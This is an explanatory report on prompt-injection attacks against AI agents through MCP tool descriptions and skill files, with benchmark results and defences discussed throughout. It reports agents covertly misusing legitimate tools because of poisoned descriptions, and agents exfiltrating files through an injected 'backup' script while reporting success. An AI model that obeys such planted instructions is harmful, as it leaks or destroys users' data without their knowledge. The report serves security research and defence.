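# Prompt injection against agent skills and tool selection, and how far integrity checks stop it

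## How does an agent get its tools and skills, and where can injected text reach them?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in text the model will read, so that the software serves the attacker instead of the user. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that act over several steps by calling tools, running commands and reading files. An agent picks its tools by reading short descriptions of them, and it learns unfamiliar tasks by reading folders of instructions called skills. Both the descriptions and the skills very often come from strangers.

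A model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the list of available tools, the user's request, and the results of the agent's earlier actions. At each step, the program around the model sends it the context, and the model produces text that may include a request to use a tool. The program, not the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the next step.

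### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

A tool is a single operation the agent can request, such as a web search or a database query. Its tool description states what the tool does and when to use it. The model usually can't see the tool's code, so it relies only on this description, the tool's name and its list of inputs.

In March 2023 OpenAI began gradually rolling out ChatGPT plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside tools. According to the launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (OpenAI, 2023), they would let ChatGPT reach current information, run computations and use third-party services. The arrangement was fairly closed. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each plugin had a manifest that fixed its permitted operations, ran its code on the provider's servers, and had to pass a review before it appeared in the store. Few developers or users adopted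 plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a public standard through which agents find and call tools offered by separate programs, called servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it on 25 November 2024 with the post *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Until then, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N custom integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs its side of the connection built only once. In July 2026, the maintainers put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP lacks the plugin store's checkpoint. Li and colleagues note that it has no mandatory review, that people typically install servers directly from source repositories, and that a server may run on the user's machine with the user's access.

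### One request, from the user's words to a tool call

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* includes a worked example with a weather tool. The sequence below follows that example, with an invented user question added.

1. Before the user types anything, the application asks each connected server for its tools. One server replies with an entry named "weather_current", a one-line description (current weather for any location worldwide) and the inputs it accepts, which are a place and an optional choice of units.
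2. The application pools the tools from all its servers into one list that the model can read.
3. The user asks whether it is warm enough to eat outside in San Francisco. The request names no tool. The model compares it with the descriptions, settles on the weather tool, and writes out a call with "San Francisco" and "imperial" filled in.
4. The application passes the call to the server. The server runs its code and returns a sentence: 68°F, partly cloudy, light winds from the west.
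5. The application adds that sentence to the context, and the model reads it and writes an answer.

By the last step, at least four parties have each written part of the context: the application's developer, the server's author, the user, and whoever supplied the weather data. They usually want the same thing, but prompt injection can happen when one of them does not.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the context. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny any call. A server's list of tools may change over time. The server should then send a notice, but only applications that have subscribed to such notices receive it. The description given to the model may therefore differ from the one the user saw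 when installing the server. A tool's name has to be unique only within its own server, so two servers may each offer a tool named "search", and the servers themselves may also have the same name.

### What a skill contains and when it loads

A tool gives an agent an operation it can perform, while a skill gives it know-how. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses web search as an example. A search function alone is a tool, but it becomes a skill when packaged with a procedure for checking for errors, falling back to an archived copy if the page does not load, and extracting the useful part. Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and published it as an open standard on 18 December. Li and colleagues count several dozen agent products that have since adopted it, including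 Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex.

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. That file has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in plain language. The folder may also hold further instruction files, reference material and scripts. Writing a skill takes no programming, which is much of the format's appeal.

An agent with fifty skills would waste most of its context if it read them all in full, so it loads them in three stages. The token counts below come from Anthropic's documentation page *Agent Skills*; a token is a word or a piece of one.

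| Stage | What enters the context | When | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | The name and description of every installed skill | Always | 100 tokens per skill |
| Activation | The body of SKILL.md | When the model judges the skill relevant | Under 5,000 tokens |
| On demand | Further files, and the output of scripts | When the instructions refer to them | None until used |

The same page illustrates these stages with a PDF skill. At startup, the agent is told only that the skill exists and that it suits work with PDF files, forms and document extraction. When a user asks for the text of a PDF and a summary, the request matches that description, so the agent reads SKILL.md. That file mentions a separate guide to filling in forms, which the agent doesn't load because the user has no form to fill in.

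The middle stage depends on the model's judgement. Developers could have the surrounding program match keywords instead, but most do not, according to the implementation guide on the standard's website, Agent Skills. The description therefore determines whether the rest of the skill runs, a decision that code would make in older software. The skill's author writes the description, and nothing in the format checks that the body does only what is described.

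When SKILL.md directs the agent to run a script, the agent receives only the output. Unlike the text of SKILL.md, the script's source code normally never enters the context. This saves tokens and makes results repeatable, but the model acts on a result without having seen the code that produced it. Even checking every line of SKILL.md would not reveal what the script did to the user's files while it ran.

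### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the simplest case, the attacker types the hostile text straight into the system. In indirect injection, the text is in material the agent fetches while working, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no access to the system. A December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the hidden line as one stretch of text, and it may follow the hidden line.

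Databases had a problem that looks very similar, and programmers solved it. Most databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname. A carelessly written program inserts whatever the visitor typed into a SQL command and sends it to the database. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname has then written part of the command, and may be able to read or alter the entire database. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank for the surname and sending the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the blank as a value to look up, never as a command.

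A language model has no second channel of this kind. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. The system prompt, a tool description and a fetched web page differ in their position and in the markers around them, but the markers are tokens as well. If the model gives more weight to the developer's text than to the web page's, it does so because of its training, and this learned behaviour can fail. Developers make attacks harder by training models to rank instructions by source, marking off outside material and running detectors over it. David C objects that all these measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, so prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection can.

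This argument is based on how models work and includes no figure for how often a particular attack will succeed against a particular model. A model could in principle become very hard to fool without any hard boundary inside it. But the argument seems to rule out the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. David C advises treating the model as a deputy that someone will sometimes manage to confuse, and limiting the harm that follows.

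Skills pose a further problem that better training on web pages would not solve. Even a model that ignored every instruction in fetched material would still have to follow its skill files, because that is what they are for. Eight days after Anthropic's launch, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, observed that a defence which looks for instructions hidden in data cannot work on a file made up entirely of instructions. The defender has to tell bad instructions from good ones, which depends on what the user wants.

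Li and colleagues credit MCP with a partial boundary because a tool call has typed inputs instead of free prose. But the tool description that leads the model to make the call is still free prose.

### Where hostile text can enter

Injected text can reach an agent mainly through tool descriptions, skill files, fetched content and saved settings. These routes differ in who writes the text and how long it keeps influencing the agent.

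A server's author writes its tool descriptions. They usually reach the model before the user has asked for anything and stay in its context whether or not it calls the tool. Because the application pools the tools of all its servers, the model reads a description from an obscure server alongside those from the user's bank or email provider. The specification requires applications to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on how the tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But an application cannot reasonably withhold the description, since the model needs it to choose a tool.

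An attacker can inject text through a skill's description, which loads at startup, its body, which loads on activation, or any further files and script output loaded after that. Agents that run on the user's own machine commonly look for skills in the folder they are working in, so a downloaded code project can include a skill the user never chose to install. The Agent Skills guide suggests loading such skills only when the user has marked the folder as trusted, to stop unknown projects from "silently injecting instructions into the agent's context". By the usual convention, a skill in the project folder also overrides the user's own skill of the same name.

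Two of the guide's other recommendations are sound for honest skills but would also help malicious ones. When a long session fills the context, the surrounding program cuts or summarises older text. The guide recommends exempting skill instructions, because an agent that loses them halfway through gets worse at the task without any visible error. It also recommends letting the agent read files in skill folders without asking the user each time.

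Fetched content covers web pages, emails, documents and anything else that a tool returns. This is the widest opening, since the attacker only has to write something that the agent will later read. Under the MCP specification, servers must sanitise what their tools return, and applications should validate it before passing it to the model. It is hard to say what that would involve for free text. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Skills can widen the opening further. Anthropic's documentation describes skills that fetch data from outside addresses as a particular risk, because the page may change even if the skill is not malicious.

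Saved settings are files of standing instructions, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of each session. The user or the user's team normally writes these files, but an agent with permission to write to the disk can usually change them too. One successful injection, by whatever route, may therefore leave text that steers every later session. Li and colleagues point out that this includes sessions in which the skill that made the change never runs.

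### Hashes, signatures and pins

Someone can inspect and approve a tool description, a skill folder or a settings file once, then later test whether the text has changed, which isn't possible with a freshly fetched web page. This test is called an integrity check, and the usual techniques for it are much older than agents.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Making a second file that matches a given hash is infeasible in practice, so a program can compare two hashes instead of two whole files. A hash covers only the data it was computed from. If a program hashes SKILL.md but not the scripts beside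 it, someone can rewrite the scripts and the hash will still match. A hash also doesn't show who wrote the file or whether it was safe when it was hashed.

A digital signature also lets people check who signed a file. The signer holds two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, then publishes it with the file. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This check is only as reliable as the evidence that the public key belongs to the named person or company, and there are several schemes for establishing that. A file containing harmful text can still pass if someone signs it with a stolen private key, or if an honest developer signs it without noticing the text.

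Pinning means recording one exact version, usually by its hash, and accepting no other. Suppose a user reads and approves a skill on Monday, and its author replaces a paragraph on Thursday. Normally the agent loads the new paragraph without telling the user because, as Li and colleagues observe, the approval applies to the skill's identity and not to a version of its content. The approval therefore carries over to later edits, whoever makes them. If the user's software had pinned Monday's version, the hashes would differ on Thursday and the software would refuse the new text until the user approved it. It would also refuse an edit that fixed a security flaw, so a pin that nobody revisits keeps old mistakes in place.

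## How can a tool's description change which tool the agent picks?

A pin keeps a tool's description as it was when the user approved it, but the tool's author may have written it to mislead from the start. A misleading description can make an agent pick the attacker's tool instead of a legitimate one. It can also change how the agent uses other tools, even if the attacker's tool never runs.

### Retrieval and selection

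In the weather example, the application gave the model its whole list of tools. A list of thousands of tools would fill the model's context, so some agents narrow the list first. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes tool selection in such agents as two steps.

The first step is retrieval. A program called a retriever turns the user's task, q, and every description in the tool library, D, into lists of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. It scores each description by its similarity to the task and keeps the k with the highest scores. This set is written `Top-k(q; D)`, or `D_k` for short.

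In the second step, selection, a language model `E` takes the task `q` and the set `D_k` of k tool descriptions and picks one tool, `d*`, so `E(q, D_k) = d*`.

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow, the library holds five tools, and k = 3. The similarity scores in this example are made up.

| Tool | Description | Similarity to the task | In the top 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Weather forecast for any city | 0.81 | Yes |
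| Radar | Map of where rain is falling now | 0.72 | Yes |
| Climate | Average monthly rainfall by region | 0.64 | Yes |
| Trains | Train times between two stations | 0.31 | No |
| Currency | Exchange rates for today | 0.08 | No |

The model reads the first three descriptions and picks the forecast tool. It never learns that the other two exist.

Suppose a stranger adds a sixth tool. If its description scores 0.50, it comes fourth and the model never reads it, however persuasive it is. If it scores 0.75, it displaces the climate tool, but the model may still pick the forecast tool. The new tool has to pass both steps, so its chance of selection is the chance that it is retrieved multiplied by the chance that the model picks it after reading the description. If the retriever keeps a tool in 90% of cases and the model picks it in half of those, the tool is selected 45% of the time.

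Shi and colleagues checked this on one task with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They wrote a description with one part aimed at retrieval and another at selection, then removed each part in turn. With only the retrieval part, the description reached the model every time, but the model picked the tool in just 5% of runs. With only the selection part, the description reached the model in 65% of runs and the model picked the tool in 63% of all runs, so it nearly always picked the tool when it saw the description. With both parts, the description reached the model every time and the model picked the tool in 99% of runs.

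If the application shows the model every tool, as in the weather example, no retrieval step filters out the attacker's tools. If k is 1, the retriever alone decides which tool the model can use. *ToolFlood* (2026) adds that a larger k gives no protection once the attacker's tools fill all k places, because the model then has no legitimate tool to pick. The model could still decline to use any tool.

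### Poisoning, shadowing and ordinary marketing

Tool poisoning means putting manipulative text in a tool's description. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as indirect injection because the text comes from a server rather than the user.

Shadowing occurs when one tool's description changes how the model understands or uses another tool. If a calendar tool's description contained a rule about sending email, that would be shadowing, even if the calendar tool worked correctly and the agent never called it.

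Researchers don't use these names consistently. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the security company Invariant Labs used "tool poisoning" to cover hidden instructions, shadowing and rug pulls (changes an author makes to a tool after it has been approved). *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) lists poisoning, shadowing, rug pulls and "preference manipulation" as separate attacks. Two success rates for "tool poisoning" may therefore measure different kinds of attack.

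Ordinary marketing also changes which tool an agent picks. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that small edits to a description can substantially shift a model's choice when several tools suit the task. The edits included more assertive wording, a claim of active maintenance and a usage example. None of these edits requires lying, and a developer with a good tool has good reason to make them.

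A tool description is marketing if it is true and limited to its own tool; otherwise it is poisoning. An author who calls a weather tool fast and well maintained is marketing it if the tool is both and does nothing hidden. If the tool also secretly copies the user's files, the same sentence is bait. Neither a person nor a model can tell which it is from the sentence alone.

### ToolHijacker

Shi and colleagues published their attack, ToolHijacker, in April 2025. They assumed an attacker who knew which task to capture, such as questions about the weather, knew the public guidelines for writing tool entries on an open platform, and could publish a tool there. The attacker could not see how users would word their requests, which other tools the library held, the value of k, or the inner workings of the retriever and the model, and could not send test queries to either of them.

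Shi and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on eight models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used two tool libraries: MetaTool, which has 199 benign tools drawn from OpenAI's old plugin store, and ToolBench, which has 9,650. For each library, they chose seven tasks and prepared 100 wordings of each, then added one malicious tool and counted how often the model picked it.

Without an attack, GPT-4o picked a correct tool from MetaTool every time. With the malicious tool present, the more successful version of the attack got GPT-4o to pick that tool in 96.43% of runs on MetaTool and 85.14% on ToolBench. The lowest attack success rate overall was 70%, against Claude 3 Haiku. In a smaller test on one task, Shi and colleagues also tried four retrievers. All four retrieved the malicious description every time, and the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time with each.

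Cruder attacks did much worse. Descriptions that just ordered the model to choose the tool succeeded in only 4.14% of runs on MetaTool. Shi and colleagues attribute such weak results to retrieval, because a bare order doesn't resemble a question about the weather and so the retriever seldom keeps it.

These results show which tool the model prefers, not whether its choice causes harm. The prompt required the model to name exactly one tool from the list, which left it little room to refuse, and the test ended once it had named one. A real agent might ask the user first, or might have no retriever.

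Shi and colleagues then tried five published defences. The ranges in the table cover both libraries and both versions of the attack.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Trains the model to obey instructions only in a protected part of its input | Attack succeeded in 92.71% to 99.71% of runs |
| SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions | Attack succeeded in 87.43% to 96.71% of runs |
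| Known-answer detection | Asks a model to repeat a set phrase placed before the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails | Missed every malicious description |
| Perplexity detection | Flags text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict | Missed 85.71% to 100% |
| Windowed perplexity detection | Applies the same test to short stretches of the text | Missed 57.14% to 100% |

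On MetaTool, the windowed test missed six of the seven descriptions (85.71%) from the more fluent version of the attack. The percentage is imprecise because each library had only seven malicious descriptions of each kind. The StruQ figure of 99.71% comes from a different model than GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that StruQ made matters worse.

Still, the failures plausibly share a cause. Shi and colleagues report that the malicious descriptions contained no jarring commands and read like relevant accounts of a tool. StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in data, but a tool description, like a skill file, is meant to influence the model.

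The attack still works on newer models. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, repeated it on GPT-5, and it succeeded in 80.85% of runs on one benchmark and 88.65% on another. In separate tests on an older model, it was slightly less effective with 20 tools on offer than with 10.

### Poisoned descriptions among real tools

ToolHijacker tries to make the agent choose the attacker's tool. In *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the poisoned tool only supplies text and never runs. The attack succeeds when that text makes the model misuse a legitimate tool. This kind of attack, called shadowing here, may be harder to notice because the agent calls only tools that the user already trusts.

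Wang and colleagues built 1,348 test cases from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers. In each case, they put a poisoned tool description in the context beside the server's own tools, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded which tool calls it wrote. Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%.

Attacks that altered a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for those that inserted an extra action before a normal task. Wang and colleagues suggest that an altered detail is harder for the model to detect because the call itself still matches the request.

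More capable models were often easier to exploit. The small model Qwen3-8B followed the poisoned text in 14.0% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more capable models being better at following instructions, including poisoned ones. Models very rarely refused outright, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the poisoned text. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which MCPTox scores as a failed attack even though in practice the agent would have run an untrusted tool.

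Wang and colleagues also moved injections into tool descriptions from an older benchmark designed for text that tools return. The attack success rate on Qwen3-8B dropped to 0.1% or less. A model's record against hostile web pages is therefore a poor guide to how it handles hostile descriptions, and probably vice versa.

*When the Manual Lies* (2026) found still higher rates across 32 test cases, each run five times in a sandbox. On GPT-4o, attacks involving command execution, code injection or leaks of sensitive information succeeded in 98% to 100% of runs. The agent also completed the user's request in at least 99% of those runs, so a user who saw only the result would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

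### Has success fallen?

The success rate of tool poisoning attacks has fallen sharply for some models but not for others. The best evidence is from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), which reports tests run in July 2026. The tests combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 software set-ups (11 frameworks for building agents and OpenAI's plain programming interface). The agents actually ran their tools, and a run counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful step, such as reading a planted file or issuing a call to the attacker's test address.

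The overall attack success rate was 22.9%. It was far lower for three recent Anthropic models: Claude Fable 5 (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%). The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at 14.5%. Refusals were rare in MCPTox, but here Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs and cited the poisoned description. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway.

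Other developers' models show no such trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at 12.4%, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 44.0% and Amazon Nova Pro at 49.7%. Mistral's results got worse, from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think that the effort each developer puts into safety training explains more of these differences than a model's size or age.

The 22.9% figure is not comparable with MCPTox's 36.5%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the 2026 tests. If the two names refer to the same model, almost all of that difference must come from the attacks, the surrounding software and the scoring. Comparisons within one study are safer, such as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5. But the low scores may still make the newer models look more resistant than they are. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that the 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, so a model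 may have seen similar attacks in training.

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the coding application Cursor. Its tool-poisoning attack succeeded in all 15 runs on each product. Shadowing succeeded in 20% of runs on Claude Desktop, 53.3% on OpenAI's platform and 6.7% on Cursor. Two add-on protections blocked only 17.9% and 28.9% of attacks on average. The first blocked 4.4% of tool-poisoning attacks, and the second doesn't cover them. Because the tool-poisoning runs repeated one attack, they show that it worked reliably but are much weaker evidence about tool poisoning in general.

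In October 2026, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, reported on nine models, among them Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. They kept the surrounding software fixed and ran each type of attack in five scenarios, three times each. The results depended heavily on the type:

- Shadowing, here meaning that a malicious server registers tools that overshadow legitimate ones, succeeded in 0.7% of runs. That is one run in 135, on a small model.
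- Descriptions that altered the details of a user's request succeeded in 43.0% of runs. Opus 4.7 never fell for them, while Gemini 3.1 always did.
- Descriptions that made the agent call an unnecessary tool first succeeded in 51.9% of runs, with 40% for Opus 4.7 and 80% for GPT-5.5.
- A tool that imitated a legitimate one succeeded in 58.5% of runs.

COPEX also has a category named "tool poisoning", which covers fabricated validation results that get past security checks. Its 26.7% success rate therefore isn't comparable with the figures above.

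The look-alike tools are the most informative test of tool selection. The attack had exactly the same success rate, 60%, against eight of the nine models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Most likely, three of the five scenarios fooled nearly every model and the other two fooled none, which would mean that the model's quality hardly mattered. Together with the GPT-5 results for ToolHijacker, this suggests that the better new models have learned to resist descriptions that contain suspicious instructions, but there is much less evidence that they can resist descriptions that merely sound right.

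An attack's average success rate can also hide large differences between models. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studied tools that web pages offer to agents, the main description-based attack succeeded in 36% of runs across three models, but the rates for the individual models were 0%, 35% and 72%.

### Checks on descriptions outside the model

Because models differ so much, a check that works with any of them would be valuable, but few products have one. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP applications and found that five did not validate a description before passing it to the model. Users could not easily check descriptions themselves. Some applications showed them during set-up, but the approval windows that appeared later could require sideways scrolling to see the full details of a call. People who approve many calls a day also stop reading those details.

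Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Shaikh and Montaruli found nearly the opposite. Their success rates ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% across models, while nine of their 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. But the two studies tested different software. Huang and colleagues examined finished applications, which add their own safeguards and approval windows. They also used the same model in all but one application, so they couldn't measure how much models vary.

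The Pydantic AI framework doesn't let two tools share a name, even if they come from different servers. This rule blocked all 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name and brought the framework's overall attack success rate down to 16.6%. Its developers don't appear to have meant the rule as a defence against poisoning, and a look-alike with a slightly different name would get past it.

Scanning the descriptions for attacks is harder. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions. Six of those nine only advised the model to use a neighbouring tool for certain jobs, which a pattern-matching program can't easily distinguish from shadowing. Birhan and colleagues used a second language model to scan each description when the tool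 was registered. Across four models, with five runs each, attacks using look-alike tools still succeeded 60% of the time.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The developers of LangChain, the most popular framework in the study, replied that their library should pass on descriptions unchanged. The team behind MCP's development kit said that applications should protect against changed tools by reviewing tool calls themselves. Microsoft answered that its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted. Haystack's maker, deepset, expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service, and promised to make that clearer in its documentation.

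## How can instructions in a skill file change what an agent does?

A tool's description can influence which operation an agent picks. A skill has a more direct effect, because once the agent has loaded SKILL.md, it treats the text as the procedure for the task. If an attacker adds a line to that procedure, the agent treats it as part of the task, so the attacker doesn't have to divert the agent from its work.

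### The first demonstration

In October 2025 Schmotz and colleagues showed this with a skill for editing presentations published by Anthropic. They added a script that sent the presentation to an outside server, and an instruction to run this "backup" script after each edit. When they asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change a slide, it changed the slide, ran the script and reported that it had made a backup.

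Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command. While it was editing, it asked for permission to run Python commands, and the researchers chose the option not to be asked again. That approval usually covered the malicious script too, so the upload went ahead without another prompt. The attack therefore depends on a user who hasn't read the whole skill and is tired of approving commands, which probably describes many users.

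The same skill failed on Claude's website because the service blocked nearly all outgoing network traffic. A modified version got around this by putting a password from the slides into a link in Claude's answer, which would leak the password if the user opened the link. The paper shows that both attacks are possible but gives no success rate for either.

### Why separating instructions from data fails

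Defences such as StruQ, which failed against ToolHijacker, divide the input into a protected part, where the model follows instructions, and a data part, where it ignores them. This makes sense for a web page or a CV, since a model can ignore every instruction in a CV and still summarise it.

A developer has to decide which part of the model's input a skill file goes in. If it goes in the protected part, the model gives a hostile line the same authority as the legitimate lines around it. If it goes in the data part, a perfectly trained model ignores the whole skill, including the useful lines. Neither choice keeps the useful lines and drops the hostile one, because the whole file has to go in one part or the other.

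Developers train models to resolve conflicting instructions using an instruction hierarchy, which typically ranks the system prompt first, the user second and fetched material last. If the user asks for a summary and a web page contains an instruction to send an email, the model should follow the user. But an instruction in a skill to make a backup doesn't conflict with anything the user has said, so a model that applied the hierarchy perfectly would still make the backup unless a higher-ranked source forbade it.

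Some stricter defences fix the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, so that later text cannot add steps. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that this approach also fails for skills, because skills are meant to add steps.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) gives evidence that resistance to injections in web pages doesn't carry over to skill files. Hand-written injections in web pages failed in all 140 multi-step runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The most successful method for hand-written injections in skill files worked in all 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4.

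The averages vary more. On Sonnet 4.6, the three methods succeeded in 40 of 120 runs, so one always worked and the other two never did. On GPT-5.4, the average across six methods was 66.8%. Saban thinks developers have trained their models hard against hostile web pages, which researchers test often, and much less against hostile skills. That is plausible, but the two sets of tests also used different tasks, attacks and scoring, so the kind of file may not explain the whole gap. The zero success rate for web pages also includes only one small test of attacks whose wording a program had optimised over many attempts. Those attacks failed in all 100 runs.

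### Skill-Inject

The benchmark Skill-Inject, published in February 2026, measures how often agents follow hostile instructions in skill files. Schmotz and colleagues took 23 skills for work such as document processing, machine learning, payments and healthcare. They wrote 30 plainly harmful injections, such as instructions to delete the user's files or encrypt them for ransom, and 41 context-dependent ones, which could be proper in one organisation and harmful in another. Pairing the injections with ordinary user tasks gave 202 pairs, 76 with plainly harmful injections and 126 with context-dependent ones.

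Each model ran in an isolated container, inside its developer's agent program (Codex for OpenAI, Claude Code for Anthropic, Gemini CLI for Google). A separate language model then read the agent's answer, the files it had left and a log of its commands to judge whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the injected action.

The context-dependent pairs ran under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no security policy. In the second, a policy in its standing instructions authorised the injected action, so carrying it out was correct. In the third, a policy warned against the action, so carrying it out was a clear failure. The table shows how often each model carried out the injected action.

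| Model | Plainly harmful | Context-dependent, no policy | With a warning | With authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
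| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |

These rates come from 82 plainly harmful and 139 context-dependent pairs per model, slightly more than the benchmark's stated totals. The paper's text gives a range of 41% to 79% for the runs without a policy, which doesn't match its detailed results. This report uses the detailed results.

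Models from the same developer differ widely in how often they carry out plainly harmful injections. GPT-5.2 carried out 18.3% of them and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68.3%. Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rates in most columns, but some of its safety may come from getting less done. When it had no policy, it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

The warning lowered the rate of forbidden actions for ten of the eleven models, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30.2% to 6.5%, while Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the forbidden actions. This is also a fair test of an instruction hierarchy, because Schmotz and colleagues put the warning in the most authoritative place they could find in each program. A model that reliably ranked the warning above the skill would have carried out none of the forbidden actions.

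With the warnings, task completion fell for only two models, GPT-5.2 (from 96.1% to 89.6%) and Opus 4.5 (from 96.1% to 85.7%), and held steady or rose for the rest.

### One backup instruction in two firms

Suppose a skill for editing presentations tells an accounting firm's agent to send a copy of every finished file to a backup server. This is legitimate if the firm's IT department runs the server and requires the copies, but if an attacker added the instruction and owns the server, the agent sends clients' files to the attacker without the firm's knowledge.

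The wording can be identical in both firms, down to the server's address. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs to know who runs the server, whether the firm has approved it, and perhaps whether the presentation is confidential. The skill could state all of this, but a thief could write the same thing, so even a cleverer agent couldn't settle the question by reading the file more carefully.

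Skill-Inject includes such a case, in which the authorising policy says that the firm has approved backups to the central server, and the warning policy says that transfers to unapproved destinations break the rules. An agent that used such policies perfectly would carry out every context-dependent injection when authorised and none when warned, a gap of 100 percentage points. The policy had some effect on most of the models, but the largest gap in the table is only 29.5 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

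Opus 4.5 carried out more of the actions when warned against them (7.2%) than when authorised to do them (1.4%). Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the attempt to make the model trust the action made it more suspicious, and in one published answer it described the policy itself as part of an attack. The benchmark counts refusing authorised actions as a loss of usefulness, but the refusals are hard to call unreasonable. The model couldn't confirm that an administrator had written the policy, and a thorough attacker might well plant matching text in two places. A policy can settle whether an action is allowed only if the model has good grounds to believe that the policy comes from the firm.

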